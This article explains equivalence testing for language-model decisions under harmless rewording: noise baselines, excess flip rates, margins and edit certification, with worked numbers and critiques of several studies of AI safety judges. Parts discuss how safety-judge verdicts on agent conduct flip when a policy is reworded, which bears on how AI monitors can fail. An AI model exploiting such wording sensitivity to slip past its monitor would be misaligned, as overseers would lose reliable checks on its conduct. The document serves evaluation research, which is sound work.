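# Equivalence testing of model decisions under harmless rewording

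## What the test asks and why a non-significant difference does not answer it

Equivalence testing of model decisions is a statistical procedure for showing that harmless changes to an input's wording change a language model's decisions by less than a stated small amount. It applies when a model picks from a short fixed list of options, such as approving or refusing an application, passing or failing an essay, or calling an agent's conduct safe or unsafe. The model should decide a case the same way when someone respaces or rephrases the input without changing its meaning. Statisticians developed the procedure for comparing drugs, and its use on language models is recent.

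### One record, four submissions

A model used as a safety judge receives a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, and it returns either "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose it returns "unsafe" for a certain record. A tester doubles a space in the policy, submits everything again and gets "unsafe". The tester then rephrases one sentence of the policy without changing its meaning and gets "safe". But when the tester resubmits the original input, unchanged, the result is also "safe". The judge's verdict on this record evidently varies even when the wording stays the same, so the paraphrase may not have caused the change.

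Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, describe a real case that looks like stronger evidence against the judge. An agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge returned "unsafe" in all three reruns of the original policy, then "safe" after the researchers moved the policy's exception clause to the front, although the exception was irrelevant to the scenario. The first verdict looks mistaken, but only the difference between the two matters here. The three matching reruns make the edit a more likely explanation than chance, but they do not prove it, since a judge that answers "safe" one time in ten on this record would still return "unsafe" three times in a row about 73% of the time.

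A decision is a model output reduced to one of a small, fixed set of labels. An item is one case given to the model in its original and reworded forms. A benign edit is a change of wording, spacing or format that should not affect the correct decision, and that the tester made without searching for a version that changes the decision. Testing edits found by such a search is a different problem. A flip is a pair of submissions of the same item that yield different decisions. Run-to-run noise is the flipping that occurs when the submitted text is identical.

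Noise of this kind is common. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judge models compared pairs of answers to 80 prompts, ten times over with the same input. The flip rate per item ran from about 3% to 8%, depending on the judge and the order of the answers, and the judges gave the same verdict in all ten runs on only 76% to 93% of the items. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports a worse case, separately from its main results, in which a judge disagreed with itself on more than a fifth of byte-identical prompts. A tester who saw a fifth of that judge's decisions change after a paraphrase could not attribute the changes to the paraphrase, because repeating the same prompt changes at least as many.

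The quantity of interest is therefore the excess flip rate, which is the share of original and reworded pairs that give different decisions minus the share of identical pairs that do. The test assesses whether this excess is small enough to ignore.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Any study covers only a sample of items and runs, so the excess it measures will differ from the true excess. A confidence interval is a range that indicates how large that error might be. The tester computes it from the data using a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

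Testers usually analyse such data with a significance test. They start with a null hypothesis, a claim assumed true for the sake of argument, which here is that rewording makes no difference. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as far from what it predicts as the observed data. If the p-value is below 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and reports a significant difference. If it isn't, many people mistakenly report that there is no difference.

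Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis, so it cannot measure how likely that hypothesis is. A high p-value means that the data would be unsurprising if rewording had no effect, but the same data might be just as unsurprising if rewording had a substantial effect.

In a hypothetical study of 50 items, 3 decisions flip on a plain rerun and 5 flip after a paraphrase, an excess of 4 percentage points. If the two counts are treated as independent, the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.46 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −7 to +15 points. The difference is not significant, but that is a poor reason to believe the paraphrase is harmless, because the result is also compatible with a paraphrase that flips an extra decision in every seven.

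Medical researchers have long made the mistake of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) considered the misreading of non-significant findings a far greater problem than treating every significant result as important. Their 2004 paper, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, discusses a trial whose investigators concluded that removing the adenoids does not prevent further ear infections, although the trial's confidence interval still allowed an absolute risk reduction of 18%. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a survey by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the investigators claimed equivalence after a non-significant result on a conventional test.

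A non-significant result can be misread in the same way in studies of language models. Weng and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the excess flip rate is zero or less. For one judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the excess was a non-significant 1.1% on rewrites that human annotators had certified as equivalent. On only the records with an uncontested verdict, the same judge's excess was 2.7%, with an interval from 0.2% to 5.3%. It was also significant, at 3.2%, on one of the two collections of records, while a figure of −2.9% on the other pulled the pooled result down. These subset figures deserve some caution, because testing more subsets makes a chance finding more likely. Even so, the pooled result did not show that the judge was insensitive to wording.

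### Changes that cancel

More data will cure a small sample. It will not cure a test that measures the wrong quantity.

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions from BBQ (a test of social bias) and MMLU (a test of general knowledge). Each model was tested on the original wording and on five controlled kinds of paraphrase, such as swapping synonyms or making the text more formal. For each model and each kind of paraphrase, the researchers ran a paired t-test, which checks whether the average question-by-question difference in correctness between the two wordings departs from zero. An answer that changes from wrong to right counts as +1, and one that changes from right to wrong counts as −1. If a paraphrase produces equal numbers of each, the average is zero no matter how many answers changed.

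Chataigner and colleagues warn that a non-significant p-value does not imply that the model is insensitive to paraphrase. They are right, but their explanation is too narrow. They write as if non-significance simply meant that answers had changed in both directions. It can also result from too few questions or from a model that really does ignore the paraphrase, and the p-value cannot distinguish these three cases. Scoring by correctness also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because the t-test records them as a difference of zero.

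Their results show the same cancellation at a coarser level. For Llama-3-8B on BBQ, accuracy over all the controlled paraphrases was only 0.12% lower, in relative terms, than on the original wording. Among those paraphrases, formal style raised accuracy by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. For Gemma3-12B, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

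The net change is the change in the overall rate of one decision, such as the share of records judged unsafe, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If rewording turns 60 of 1,000 decisions from safe to unsafe and another 60 from unsafe to safe, the net change is zero but the flip rate is 12%. The net change might be a reasonable measure for a benchmark that reports only an average score, but the flip rate will matter to the 120 people or agents whose outcome depended on the phrasing.

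### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test begins from the opposite presumption. The tester first sets a margin, the largest change that counts as too small to matter, and then takes as the null hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. Writing e for the true excess flip rate and M for the margin:

- null hypothesis: e ≥ M
- alternative: e < M

Rejecting this null hypothesis is positive evidence that the excess lies below the margin. The burden of proof is now on the tester who claims sameness, so a weak study no longer favors that claim. With a margin of 5 points, the 50-item study above does not establish sameness, because its data are compatible with an excess well over 5 points. The tester has to gather enough data to rule out effects large enough to matter.

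The test uses a margin because showing an excess of exactly zero would require an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* explains for drug trials. Testers must fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise they could always choose one slightly larger than the largest excess the data don't rule out.

Even with this reversal, the test can give a wrong answer, and it cannot correct for a badly chosen quantity. An equivalence test of the net change would pass the model with 60 flips each way. Failure to reject also does not show that the effect is large. In Halsey's hypothetical comparison of red deer heart rates during walking and rutting, a difference under ten beats a minute in either direction counts as meaningless. A conventional test gives p = 0.245, which many researchers would report as no difference. Tests against the two margins give p = 0.003 on one side and p = 0.437 on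 the other, so a meaningful difference remains possible in one direction and the data are inconclusive. If the second value had been 0.01, as in another version of the example, the investigator could have ruled out a meaningful difference in either direction.

Equivalence tests in language-model research can also be inconclusive. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that claims of equivalence in model evaluation need equivalence tests. It compared three pairs of measurement conditions on 198 hard science questions, with the margin fixed in advance, and all three comparisons were inconclusive. A conventional analysis would have found no significant difference in two of them, and an incautious author could have reported this as agreement.

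A result can also be both significant and equivalent, because the significance test checks whether the excess differs from zero and the equivalence test checks whether it is within the margin. If a very large study puts the excess between 0.5 and 1.5 points and the margin is 3, then rewording has an effect, but it is too small to matter.

### Where the method comes from

Halsey credits the idea of testing against a smallest effect of importance to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. Its best-known form comes from the regulation of generic drugs, where a manufacturer must show that a new formulation delivers about as much of the active substance into the blood as the original does. Schuirmann (1987), of the US Food and Drug Administration, described the procedure now called TOST in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. One test tries to reject a difference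 at or below the lower margin, and the other tries to reject a difference at or above the upper margin. The investigator concludes equivalence only if both tests reject. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that an ordinary 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. Schuirmann held that the margins should be set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" Non-inferiority trials, which try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the current one by more than a margin, use only one of the two tests.

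Schuirmann criticized a rule that investigators still find natural. They would call two things equivalent if a conventional test found no significant difference and a calculation suggested that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. He showed that this rule can absurdly penalize precise measurement. In his example, the margins are 20 units either way. A measured difference of 10 units with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 6 passes as equivalent. The same difference with a standard error of 2 fails, because it is now significantly different from zero. Under TOST, the more precise study is the one that can pass.

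### One side or two

The excess flip rate needs only a one-sided test, because only a large value is bad. An excess below zero would mean that the edit disturbs decisions less than a plain rerun does, which is not a problem. The tester therefore needs a single upper bound, a value that the true excess will rarely exceed, and compares it with the margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power (the chance of reaching the conclusion when it is true).

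A test of the net change usually needs both a lower and an upper margin, because a safety judge that drifts towards "safe" lets harmful conduct through and one that drifts towards "unsafe" blocks harmless work. TOST uses both margins, which need not be the same size. Such drift does occur under edits that ought to be irrelevant. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review-committee notes to a policy, most of the resulting flips were from safe to unsafe. If drift in only one direction matters, a one-sided test of the net change is enough, provided the tester names the direction before looking at the results.

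The tester first defines the decision, collects the items, writes the benign edits and has people check that each edit preserves the meaning. The tester then sets the margin, the error rate and the number of items before gathering any data. After submitting every original at least twice and every reworded version at least once, the tester subtracts the disagreement between identical runs from the flip rate and computes a one-sided upper bound on the difference. A parallel run with edits that should change the decision checks whether the set-up can detect a change. If it can, and the bound is below the margin, the tester may claim equivalence for edits of the kind tested. If the bound is not below the margin, equivalence remains unproven.

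## Making harmless edits and checking that they preserve the question

An edit meant to be harmless can accidentally change the meaning. The correct decision may then change too, so a flip may only show that the model read the new text properly. Faulty edits usually add flips, which makes an equivalence test harder to pass. If the upper bound still falls below the margin, a few faulty edits do little to weaken the result. They are a bigger problem for a claim that a model is oversensitive to wording, because they could account for the whole finding.

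### Classes of edit

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 edits for testing language models, including many of the usual ones. The weakest change only spacing or punctuation. Doubling a space in a policy is about as harmless as an edit can be, although spacing may affect the meaning of program code or a table. Changing punctuation is riskier. An instruction to delete "the records, which are out of date" covers all the records, but without the comma it covers only the outdated ones. One edit in the catalogue drops apostrophes, which turns "it's" into "its" and would turn "we're" into "were".

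Readers can usually recover a misspelled word, so most typing errors leave the question intact. The dangerous errors are those that produce another real word. For example, typing "now" instead of "not" turns "The agent may not share this file" into a permission.

Edits of format and order change the layout but not the words, for example by turning a numbered list into bullets or swapping two paragraphs. Replacing numbers with bullets breaks a policy that refers elsewhere to "rule 3". Swapping two rules can change the outcome if the policy tells the judge to apply the first rule that fits. Tran also warns that formatting a text as a code block can lead a model to treat prose as code.

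Replacing words with synonyms can change what a clause covers. Weng and colleagues illustrate their synonym edits with the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization", which they reword to forbid "disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". They class this kind of edit as equivalent, but an employer can authorize a disclosure that the person concerned never consented to. A judge that took both clauses literally could therefore correctly reach different verdicts on the same record.

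Syntactic changes keep most of the words but restructure the sentence. A passive version of the same clause that left out "by the agent" would bind everyone, and moving "only" by one word can change what a rule permits. A full paraphrase combines the risks of changing synonyms and syntax, and the writer may also drop or invent a condition. Translating a text into another language and back is a common way to paraphrase it, and Tran notes that the result drifts further when the intermediate language is more distant.

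This ordering reflects how much an edit usually disturbs the text, which is a poor guide to whether it preserves the meaning. A careful paraphrase may preserve the meaning better than a carelessly placed comma. Tran tried to measure preservation by having a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compare each edited text with its original. The model labelled the meaning as unchanged every time for edits to layout, padding and equivalent conventions, such as curly and straight quotation marks, but only 74% of the time for edits to individual words. These figures come from only six input texts. The model also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", so its labels are weak evidence that an edit preserves the question.

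### Rewording the instruction or the case

A tester can reword either the instruction, such as a policy or a grading rule, or the case to be decided. *JudgeSense* tests rewording of the instruction alone and keeps the statement or summary being judged identical, byte for byte. Weng and colleagues likewise reworded the policy and left the record of the agent's conduct unchanged. Neither study measures the effect of rewording the case.

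The policy determines which facts matter and the case record supplies them, so a model could easily be steady when one is reworded and erratic when the other is. A mistake in a reworded policy affects every case judged under it, while a mistake in a reworded case affects only that case. However, a tester can check a handful of reworded policies word by word, which is hardly possible with a thousand reworded cases.

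The wording of a case may also be part of the evidence. Typing errors matter in an essay that the model grades for spelling. Changing an agent's statement to a customer from "I guarantee a return" to "I expect a return" changes what the agent did. A tester who expects both texts to vary in use needs a bound for each, and preferably one for rewording both at once, since two changes together may have an effect that neither has alone.

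### Human certification

Weng and colleagues checked their rewritten policies more thoroughly than most. GPT-5.4-thinking, which was not one of the judges being tested, wrote the rewrites. An automatic filter then discarded any that were identical to the original, much longer or shorter than it, or missing the words for the verdict. More than 92% of the rewrites of each type passed the filter.

Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original and rated six dimensions as "preserved", "weakened" or "broken". The dimensions were the force of the wording (must, should or may), the behavior covered, the exceptions allowed, which party had the burden of justification, the default verdict when the evidence was uncertain, and how severe an action had to be to count as unsafe. The annotators gave these ratings before making an overall judgment, so that a general impression would not influence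 them. A pair counted as equivalent only if all three annotators rated all six dimensions as preserved.

On the first pass, 97% of the edits to syntax, synonyms and the position of exceptions met this standard. The generator rewrote the other 3% with the same prompt, and the annotators rated the new versions until they passed. Weng and colleagues report 500 annotated pairs, but 500 records with three such rewrites each would make 1,500. Their claim that annotators certified every pair can be true only if many records shared a rewritten policy or the annotators rated more than the 500 pairs reported.

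A 97% pass rate could reflect good rewrites or lenient annotators. Weng and colleagues also had the annotators rate edits designed to change the meaning, such as replacing "must not" with "should avoid". The annotators still rated all six dimensions as preserved in 30% of those pairs. The researchers attribute this to the generator failing to change the meaning, but the annotators might equally have missed the change.

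Suppose the annotators miss 30% of real changes in meaning and never reject a sound rewrite. A 3% rejection rate then implies that about 4.3% of the first drafts changed the meaning and about 1.3% of the accepted pairs still do, which would hardly matter. But accidental changes are probably subtler than deliberate ones, and if the annotators miss 70% of them, about 7% of the accepted pairs change the meaning. If most of those pairs also flipped the decision, they could produce an excess flip rate of several percentage points in a judge that made no mistakes. A tester can estimate the miss rate by including pairs with a known change of meaning in the set to be certified, without telling the annotators which they are.

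### Moving an exception to the front

The most doubtful of the certified edits moves an exception from the middle of a policy to the beginning. Weng and colleagues defend it by treating a policy as a decision rule. They argue that the order of the clauses implies no priority and that a judge should apply the whole policy wherever the exception appears. They concede that the move may make an obligation more prominent.

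Their own illustration adds an explicit permission as well as making the exception more prominent. The original clause only forbids sharing private information without verified authorization, but the rewrite opens with "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable." A judge might reasonably let that permission cover an authorized disclosure that does harm in some other way. The added permission can't explain every flip, though. In another of their cases, an agent had republished an article from a public-health website, and the judge DeepSeek-V3.2 went from "safe" to "unsafe" when the exception moved to the front.

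Weng and colleagues do exclude a similar edit from the equivalent class. It rewrites a policy that starts with what is unsafe so that it starts with what is safe, and they accept that this can change the default verdict on borderline evidence. The distinction between this edit and moving the exceptions is defensible but thin, and they sensibly also analysed their results without the moved exceptions. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all flips occurred on clear-cut records under supposedly equivalent edits. Without the moved exceptions, the range was 15.1% to 34.4% of the remaining flips, so the finding does not depend on them. An equivalence test can handle a disputed edit the same way, by computing the bound with and without it, provided the tester decides in advance which bound to judge the claim by.

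### Structural checks and an inverted question

Human certification is slow, and *JudgeSense* offers a faster check by program. Its 20 instruction templates form 40 pairs, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The program verifies that both templates in a pair require the same labels, that no label stands for opposite conclusions, that each template uses the vocabulary of its task, and that the two are not near-duplicates. All the templates pass.

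*JudgeSense* acknowledges that this does not show that two instructions ask for the same judgment. Nobody scored the 40 pairs for equivalence. A model-based check had returned unanimous agreement, but the paper discards it as circular because the validators had consulted the program that generated the pairs. Differences within pairs also remain. In the task of choosing the more relevant of two passages, one template introduces the query 9% of the way through and another 46% of the way through. Reading difficulty differs by up to 3.7 school grades within a pair. An advantage of the design is that a skeptical reader can go through all 40 pairs in an afternoon.

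The check on labels exists because of a mistake in the first version of *JudgeSense*, which the researchers later withdrew. One template asked whether a response contained factual errors and instructed the judge to answer "no" if it was accurate. The other templates asked whether the response was correct, so the right answer for an accurate response was "yes". A judge that answered both questions correctly therefore gave opposite labels, and the scoring counted this as a flip.

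Inverting even one template can greatly inflate the flip rate. Suppose a study has five templates, uses all ten pairs equally often, and inverts one template. That template appears in four of the ten pairs, so a consistent judge seems to flip on 40% of items. Subtracting repeat disagreement does not correct this, because the judge gives the same answer every time it sees the same question. The researchers noticed that the apparent flip rate was almost identical for every judge, which suggested a fault in the test, and they removed inverted templates from the new version. A tester who wants to keep an inverted template can convert its answers to the common labels before counting, but the comparison then partly measures whether the model can handle a negated question.

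### How much the choice of edit matters

Different classes of edit can lead to different verdicts on the same model, even when the edits are sound. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to sort conditions from regulations and other rules into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgment. Rhodes then reworded the conditions, which were the cases to be decided. In one arm, Claude Haiku wrote paraphrases and checked them for equivalence. In the other, fixed templates put neutral wording around each condition, with no model involved.

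| Model | Paraphrase: disputed / clear | Templates: disputed / clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% / 8% | 44% / 7% |
| Claude Opus | 28% / 6% | 33% / 5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% / 8% | 13% / 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% / 10% | 20% / 27% |

The table gives the share of conditions on which each model contradicted its own label, split by whether the four models disagreed or all agreed on the condition. Under paraphrase, GPT-4o looked nearly stable, and its rates for disputed and agreed conditions did not differ significantly. Under templates, it was the least stable of the four. Rhodes attributes the apparent stability to GPT-4o's bias towards answering "judgment", which was so strong that paraphrases rarely changed its answer, whereas the templates did. Sonnet showed the reverse pattern. A tester who used only paraphrases would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for template edits.

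These figures are not excess flip rates as defined here. A condition counted as flipped if the model contradicted itself across several variants, so the share tends to grow with the number of variants. The clear conditions were also reworded, so they do not measure run-to-run noise. However, Rhodes found that GPT-4o reproduced 97.2% of its labels on a plain rerun months later. Disputed conditions are probably noisier than average, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the 44% share.

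GPT-4o was more sensitive to the lighter edit. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, found the opposite tendency across 68 combinations of model, question set and agent set-up, using questions in arithmetic, advanced mathematics and multi-document research. When the amount of changed text was matched, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or adding an irrelevant sentence did. The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations.

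The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size may depend a good deal on how Zhang and Guo made the edits. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the paraphrases and synonyms, and a larger model from the same family to check that these kept the correct answer. They made the presentation edits with ordinary code, so any paraphrase that altered the question but passed the check would widen the gap. They also tried other generators on eight combinations. The correlation between the gaps obtained with Qwen2.5-3B and those obtained with MiMo-v2.5-Pro was only 0.34, which is indistinguishable from no correlation with so few combinations.

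Other checks give further reason for caution. When a second model re-judged a sample of the answers, its agreement with the first was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. On a larger, held-out Qwen model, the gap averaged about one point in the four combinations where the researchers had predicted it would appear. Subtracting one group of edits from the other cancels some noise, but Zhang and Guo report no identical reruns, so readers cannot calculate the excess flip rate of either group. The answers also were not decisions from a short fixed list, so the 19.69-point figure should not be applied to a judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe".

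### What to record about the edits

A bound on the excess flip rate describes an average over a population of edits, and the procedure that produced the edits defines that population. For edits written by a model, the tester should record the model and its exact version, the prompt, the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), the filter, and the share of candidates rejected at each stage. For edits made by code, the code and its random seed are enough. A class name such as "typos" is not enough because, as Tran points out, it may refer to different edits in different studies. When a tester combines edits, their order also matters. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

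The rejection rate needs recording because the bound covers only the edits that pass the filter. If the filter model interprets language much as the tested model does, it will tend to reject the edits that would have flipped the decision, and the bound will be too low. Replacing failed edits can also put the products of two quite different processes under the same label. When Qwen2.5-3B repeatedly failed to produce a usable rewrite, Zhang and Guo's program substituted words by a fixed rule instead.

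Some studies test only a fixed set of wordings. *JudgeSense* describes its templates as "not a sample", and its intervals apply only to those particular strings. A random sample from a documented generator also supports claims about other rewrites that the same generator, prompt and filter would produce for similar items, but not about rewrites by another model or by the people who will actually write the policies.

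The tester should also assign edits to items at random and keep the list. When *JudgeSense* was being rebuilt, a regular rotation of templates matched the alternation of correct and incorrect statements, so the template pair alone revealed the answer. Exact model versions matter because providers change and withdraw their models. Rhodes cannot reconstruct the original panel because the provider has retired one model and the study identified another only by a name that can refer to different versions over time. Weng and colleagues propose a standard reporting form, the Judge Card, with entries for the judge's version, the date, the policy and the number of reruns. A tester who adopts the form should add the missing entries for the generator, its prompt, the filter and the rejection rate.

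## Separating changed decisions from run-to-run noise

The tester then submits the original and edited versions of every item and compares the decisions. Two more studies show how many decisions can flip in opposite directions and cancel out in the net change.

### Changed answers behind a steady average

Tran previews an unpublished study in which several models answered ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One edit swapped in easily confused words. Accuracy hardly changed for any model, but about fifty answers changed on each, or about 4% if the study used all 1,172 questions in the standard test set. A program compared the probabilities the models gave to the fixed options instead of having them write out answers. This leaves little room for run-to-run noise, so the edit probably caused most of these changes.

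*SecJev* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The researchers trained four small models to make security decisions and paraphrased 100 test questions from each of 14 tasks. In one task, the model decides whether a message from a vehicle has been manipulated. The largest model's accuracy was 69% on the original questions and 68% on the paraphrases, but it gave the same answer to both versions of only 77 questions. Because the task allows only two answers, each of the 23 changes made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The model got one fewer question right after paraphrasing, so 12 answers became wrong and 11 became right.

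Over all 1,400 questions, the same model made 25 new errors and corrected 24, so its accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Its answers agreed on 96.43% of the pairs, which implies 50 changes, so one answer must have changed from one wrong option to another. Nearly half of the changes came from the vehicle-message task, which readers could not tell from the overall accuracy.

Some of these changes might have occurred without the paraphrase. For their three smaller models, Chen and colleagues resubmitted questions one at a time and got the same predictions, including all 163 answers that had changed after a paraphrase or a reordering of the options. If chance had caused those changes, some should have disappeared. The largest model ran only in fixed batches, which the researchers sorted by question length. A paraphrase usually differs in length from its original, so the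 two may have been in different batches, which alone can occasionally change an answer.

When a tester submits identical input twice, a change from "safe" to "unsafe" is as likely as the reverse, because nothing distinguishes one run from the other. These flips cancel on average in the net change, so it needs no correction for noise, but they all count toward the flip rate.

### Why identical input can give different decisions

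A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At a temperature above zero, the software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

Even without random sampling, a model often gives different results for the same input, because computers round their numbers. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits the sums inside a model into parts, and the order in which it combines them can depend on how many other requests it is handling. Other customers' requests can therefore change the last digits of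 a token's probability.

This can change the verdict when "safe" and "unsafe" are nearly tied, but not when one token is well ahead. A judge that writes out its reasoning first is more likely to be affected, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument. Providers may also run a model on several kinds of hardware or update it without notice.

Chen and colleagues scored Kev-9B, the general-purpose model from which they built their largest one, twice on the same 21,634 questions, first in batches and then one at a time. Its average accuracy over the 14 tasks was 69.82% in batches and 69.79% one at a time, so a few answers must have changed without any rewording. Other details of the software may also have differed between the two runs.

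Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a judge will repeat its decisions. *JudgeSense* ran 24 of its 25 judges at temperature zero; the other, Claude Opus 4.7, does not accept a temperature setting. Repeat agreement, the share of identical pairs that gave the same decision, was at least 99% in 33 of the 98 combinations of judge and task, but fell as low as 63% in others. A tester has to measure the noise at the temperature and other settings that the deployed system will use.

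The repeat runs also have to be independent of one another. If the provider stores the answer to a prompt and returns it when the prompt is repeated, the repeats will never disagree, and all the noise will look like an effect of wording. So will the effect of any model update if the tester runs the originals on Monday and the rewordings on Friday, with the update in between. Submitting all the runs in random order, with stored answers switched off, avoids both problems.

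### Subtracting the noise of both wordings

Take a single item. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain label under the original wording, and q the probability that it gives the same label under the reworded version. The sign Σ means adding up over all the labels. Two independent runs agree if both give the first label, or both give the second, and so on. One run of each wording therefore agrees with probability Σpq, two runs of the original with probability Σp², and two runs of the rewording with probability Σq². This gives three rates of disagreement:

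- across the two wordings: 1 − Σpq
- between runs of the original: 1 − Σp²
- between runs of the rewording: 1 − Σq²

Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the rate across wordings leaves

½Σp² + ½Σq² − Σpq = ½Σ(p − q)²

This sum of squares is never negative, and it is zero only if both wordings give every label the same probability. *JudgeSense* states the same formula with the sign reversed because it measures agreement. It also notes that any difference between the two prompts' probabilities makes a null hypothesis of exactly zero false before anyone collects data. Rejecting that hypothesis mainly shows that the study was large enough to detect the difference, which is another reason to test against a margin.

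Many testers repeat only the original. Subtracting its repeat disagreement alone leaves

Σp² − Σpq = Σp(p − q)

which can be negative. With only two labels, and with p and q as the probabilities of "yes", the formulas become (p − q)² when both wordings supply the noise baseline and (2p − 1)(p − q) when only the original does.

Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.9 under the original wording and 0.8 under the rewording. If each wording is run once, the two decisions agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so they disagree 26% of the time. Two runs of the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the original and 32% for the rewording, an average of 25%. Subtracting this average from 26% leaves an excess of 1 percentage point, while subtracting only the original's rate leaves 8 points. If the wordings swap roles, subtracting the average still leaves 1 point,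 but subtracting only the original's rate gives −6.

| Chance of "yes", original → reworded | Flip rate | Repeat disagreement, original / reworded | Excess, both baselines | Excess, original's only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.8 | 26% | 18% / 32% | 1 point | 8 points |
| 0.8 → 0.9 | 26% | 32% / 18% | 1 point | −6 points |
| 0.6 → 0.4 | 52% | 48% / 48% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 1 → 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% | 100 points | 100 points |

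The two results differ by half the gap between the repeat rates. In the first row the gap is 14 points, so the results differ by 7 points (1 versus 8). A study that repeats only the originals mixes a shift in the decisions with a change in how noisy they are. If the rewordings are on average as noisy as the originals, the change in noise cancels over the whole set of items and repeating only the originals does no harm, but that is hard to know without repeating the rewordings too. A language model that writes the rewordings may well produce clearer text than the original policy, which would make the judge's decisions steadier and lower the estimate. This error is dangerous in an equivalence test because it makes the judge look less sensitive to rewording than it is.

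Two runs of the original and one of the rewording are enough to compute an excess, but the fourth run is worth paying for. With two labels and two runs of each wording, the calculation for each item is simple. The tester averages the disagreements over the four pairs that cross wordings and subtracts the average of the two repeat disagreements. An item scores:

- 1 if each wording gives the same decision twice but the two decisions differ
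- −½ if both wordings give one decision of each kind
- 0 in every other case

The average score over all items estimates the excess flip rate. If 20 of 500 items reverse cleanly and 10 split under both wordings, the estimate is (20 − 5) / 500, or 3%.

An estimate of the excess can fall below zero even though the true excess cannot. In *JudgeSense*, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an estimated excess of −1.9 points when it chooses the better of two responses, with an interval from −5.8 to 1.2, which is ordinary sampling error. Rounding such values up to zero before averaging would bias the average upwards.

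*JudgeSense* is unclear about its baseline. A diagram shows four runs per item, two for each wording, but the text describes repeating one template. The paper's formula holds in general only if the baseline includes repeated runs of both wordings.

### What a small excess means for a noisy model

Because the formula squares the difference, the excess can be small even when a rewording reverses the more likely decision. In the third row of the table, such a reversal produces an excess of only 4 points.

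If a model always gives the same decision for the same text, every probability is 0 or 1, and each flipped item contributes 1 to the average. An excess of 2 points then means that 2% of the items flipped, so 20 of 1,000 applicants would get a different decision because of the wording. For a noisy model with two labels, the same excess means that the average squared shift in probability is 0.02, which is a root-mean-square shift of about 14 points. If the rewording lowers every applicant's chance of approval by 14 points, about 140 fewer applicants per 1,000 would be approved.

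The net change in that example is seven times the excess flip rate. With two labels, an excess of e allows a net change as large as √e, so a tight bound on the excess only loosely limits the net change of a noisy model. A tester who cares about the overall approval rate has to test the net change separately, but can use data from the same runs.

When a system draws its decision at random from probabilities that the tester can read, the tester can compare p and q directly, without repeat runs. This doesn't work for a judge that writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning varies from run to run and the final probabilities vary with it. It also doesn't work for the SecJev models, which report a probability for every option but always choose the most probable one. For these models, a reported probability of 0.6 does not mean that the decision would change in four runs out of ten.

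### Comparing one run with a majority

Weng and colleagues ran each original policy three times and each rewrite once. They estimated the noise from the three pairs of original runs and offered a proof that the resulting excess flip rate is unbiased. In the proof, the flip rate is the chance that one run under the rewrite differs from one run under the original. However, they also define an "anchor verdict" for each item, the majority verdict of the three original runs, and in a later argument about combining judges they describe a flip as a departure from that anchor. They do not specify in the proof which comparison they used on the data.

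The difference matters because a majority is steadier than a single run. Suppose that rewording has no effect and the judge answers "unsafe" with probability 0.9 under both policies. The majority of three runs is "unsafe" with probability 0.972. A single run under the rewrite differs from that majority 12.2% of the time, while two single runs differ 18% of the time. Subtracting 18% from 12.2% gives an excess of about −6 points, even though the rewording has no effect.

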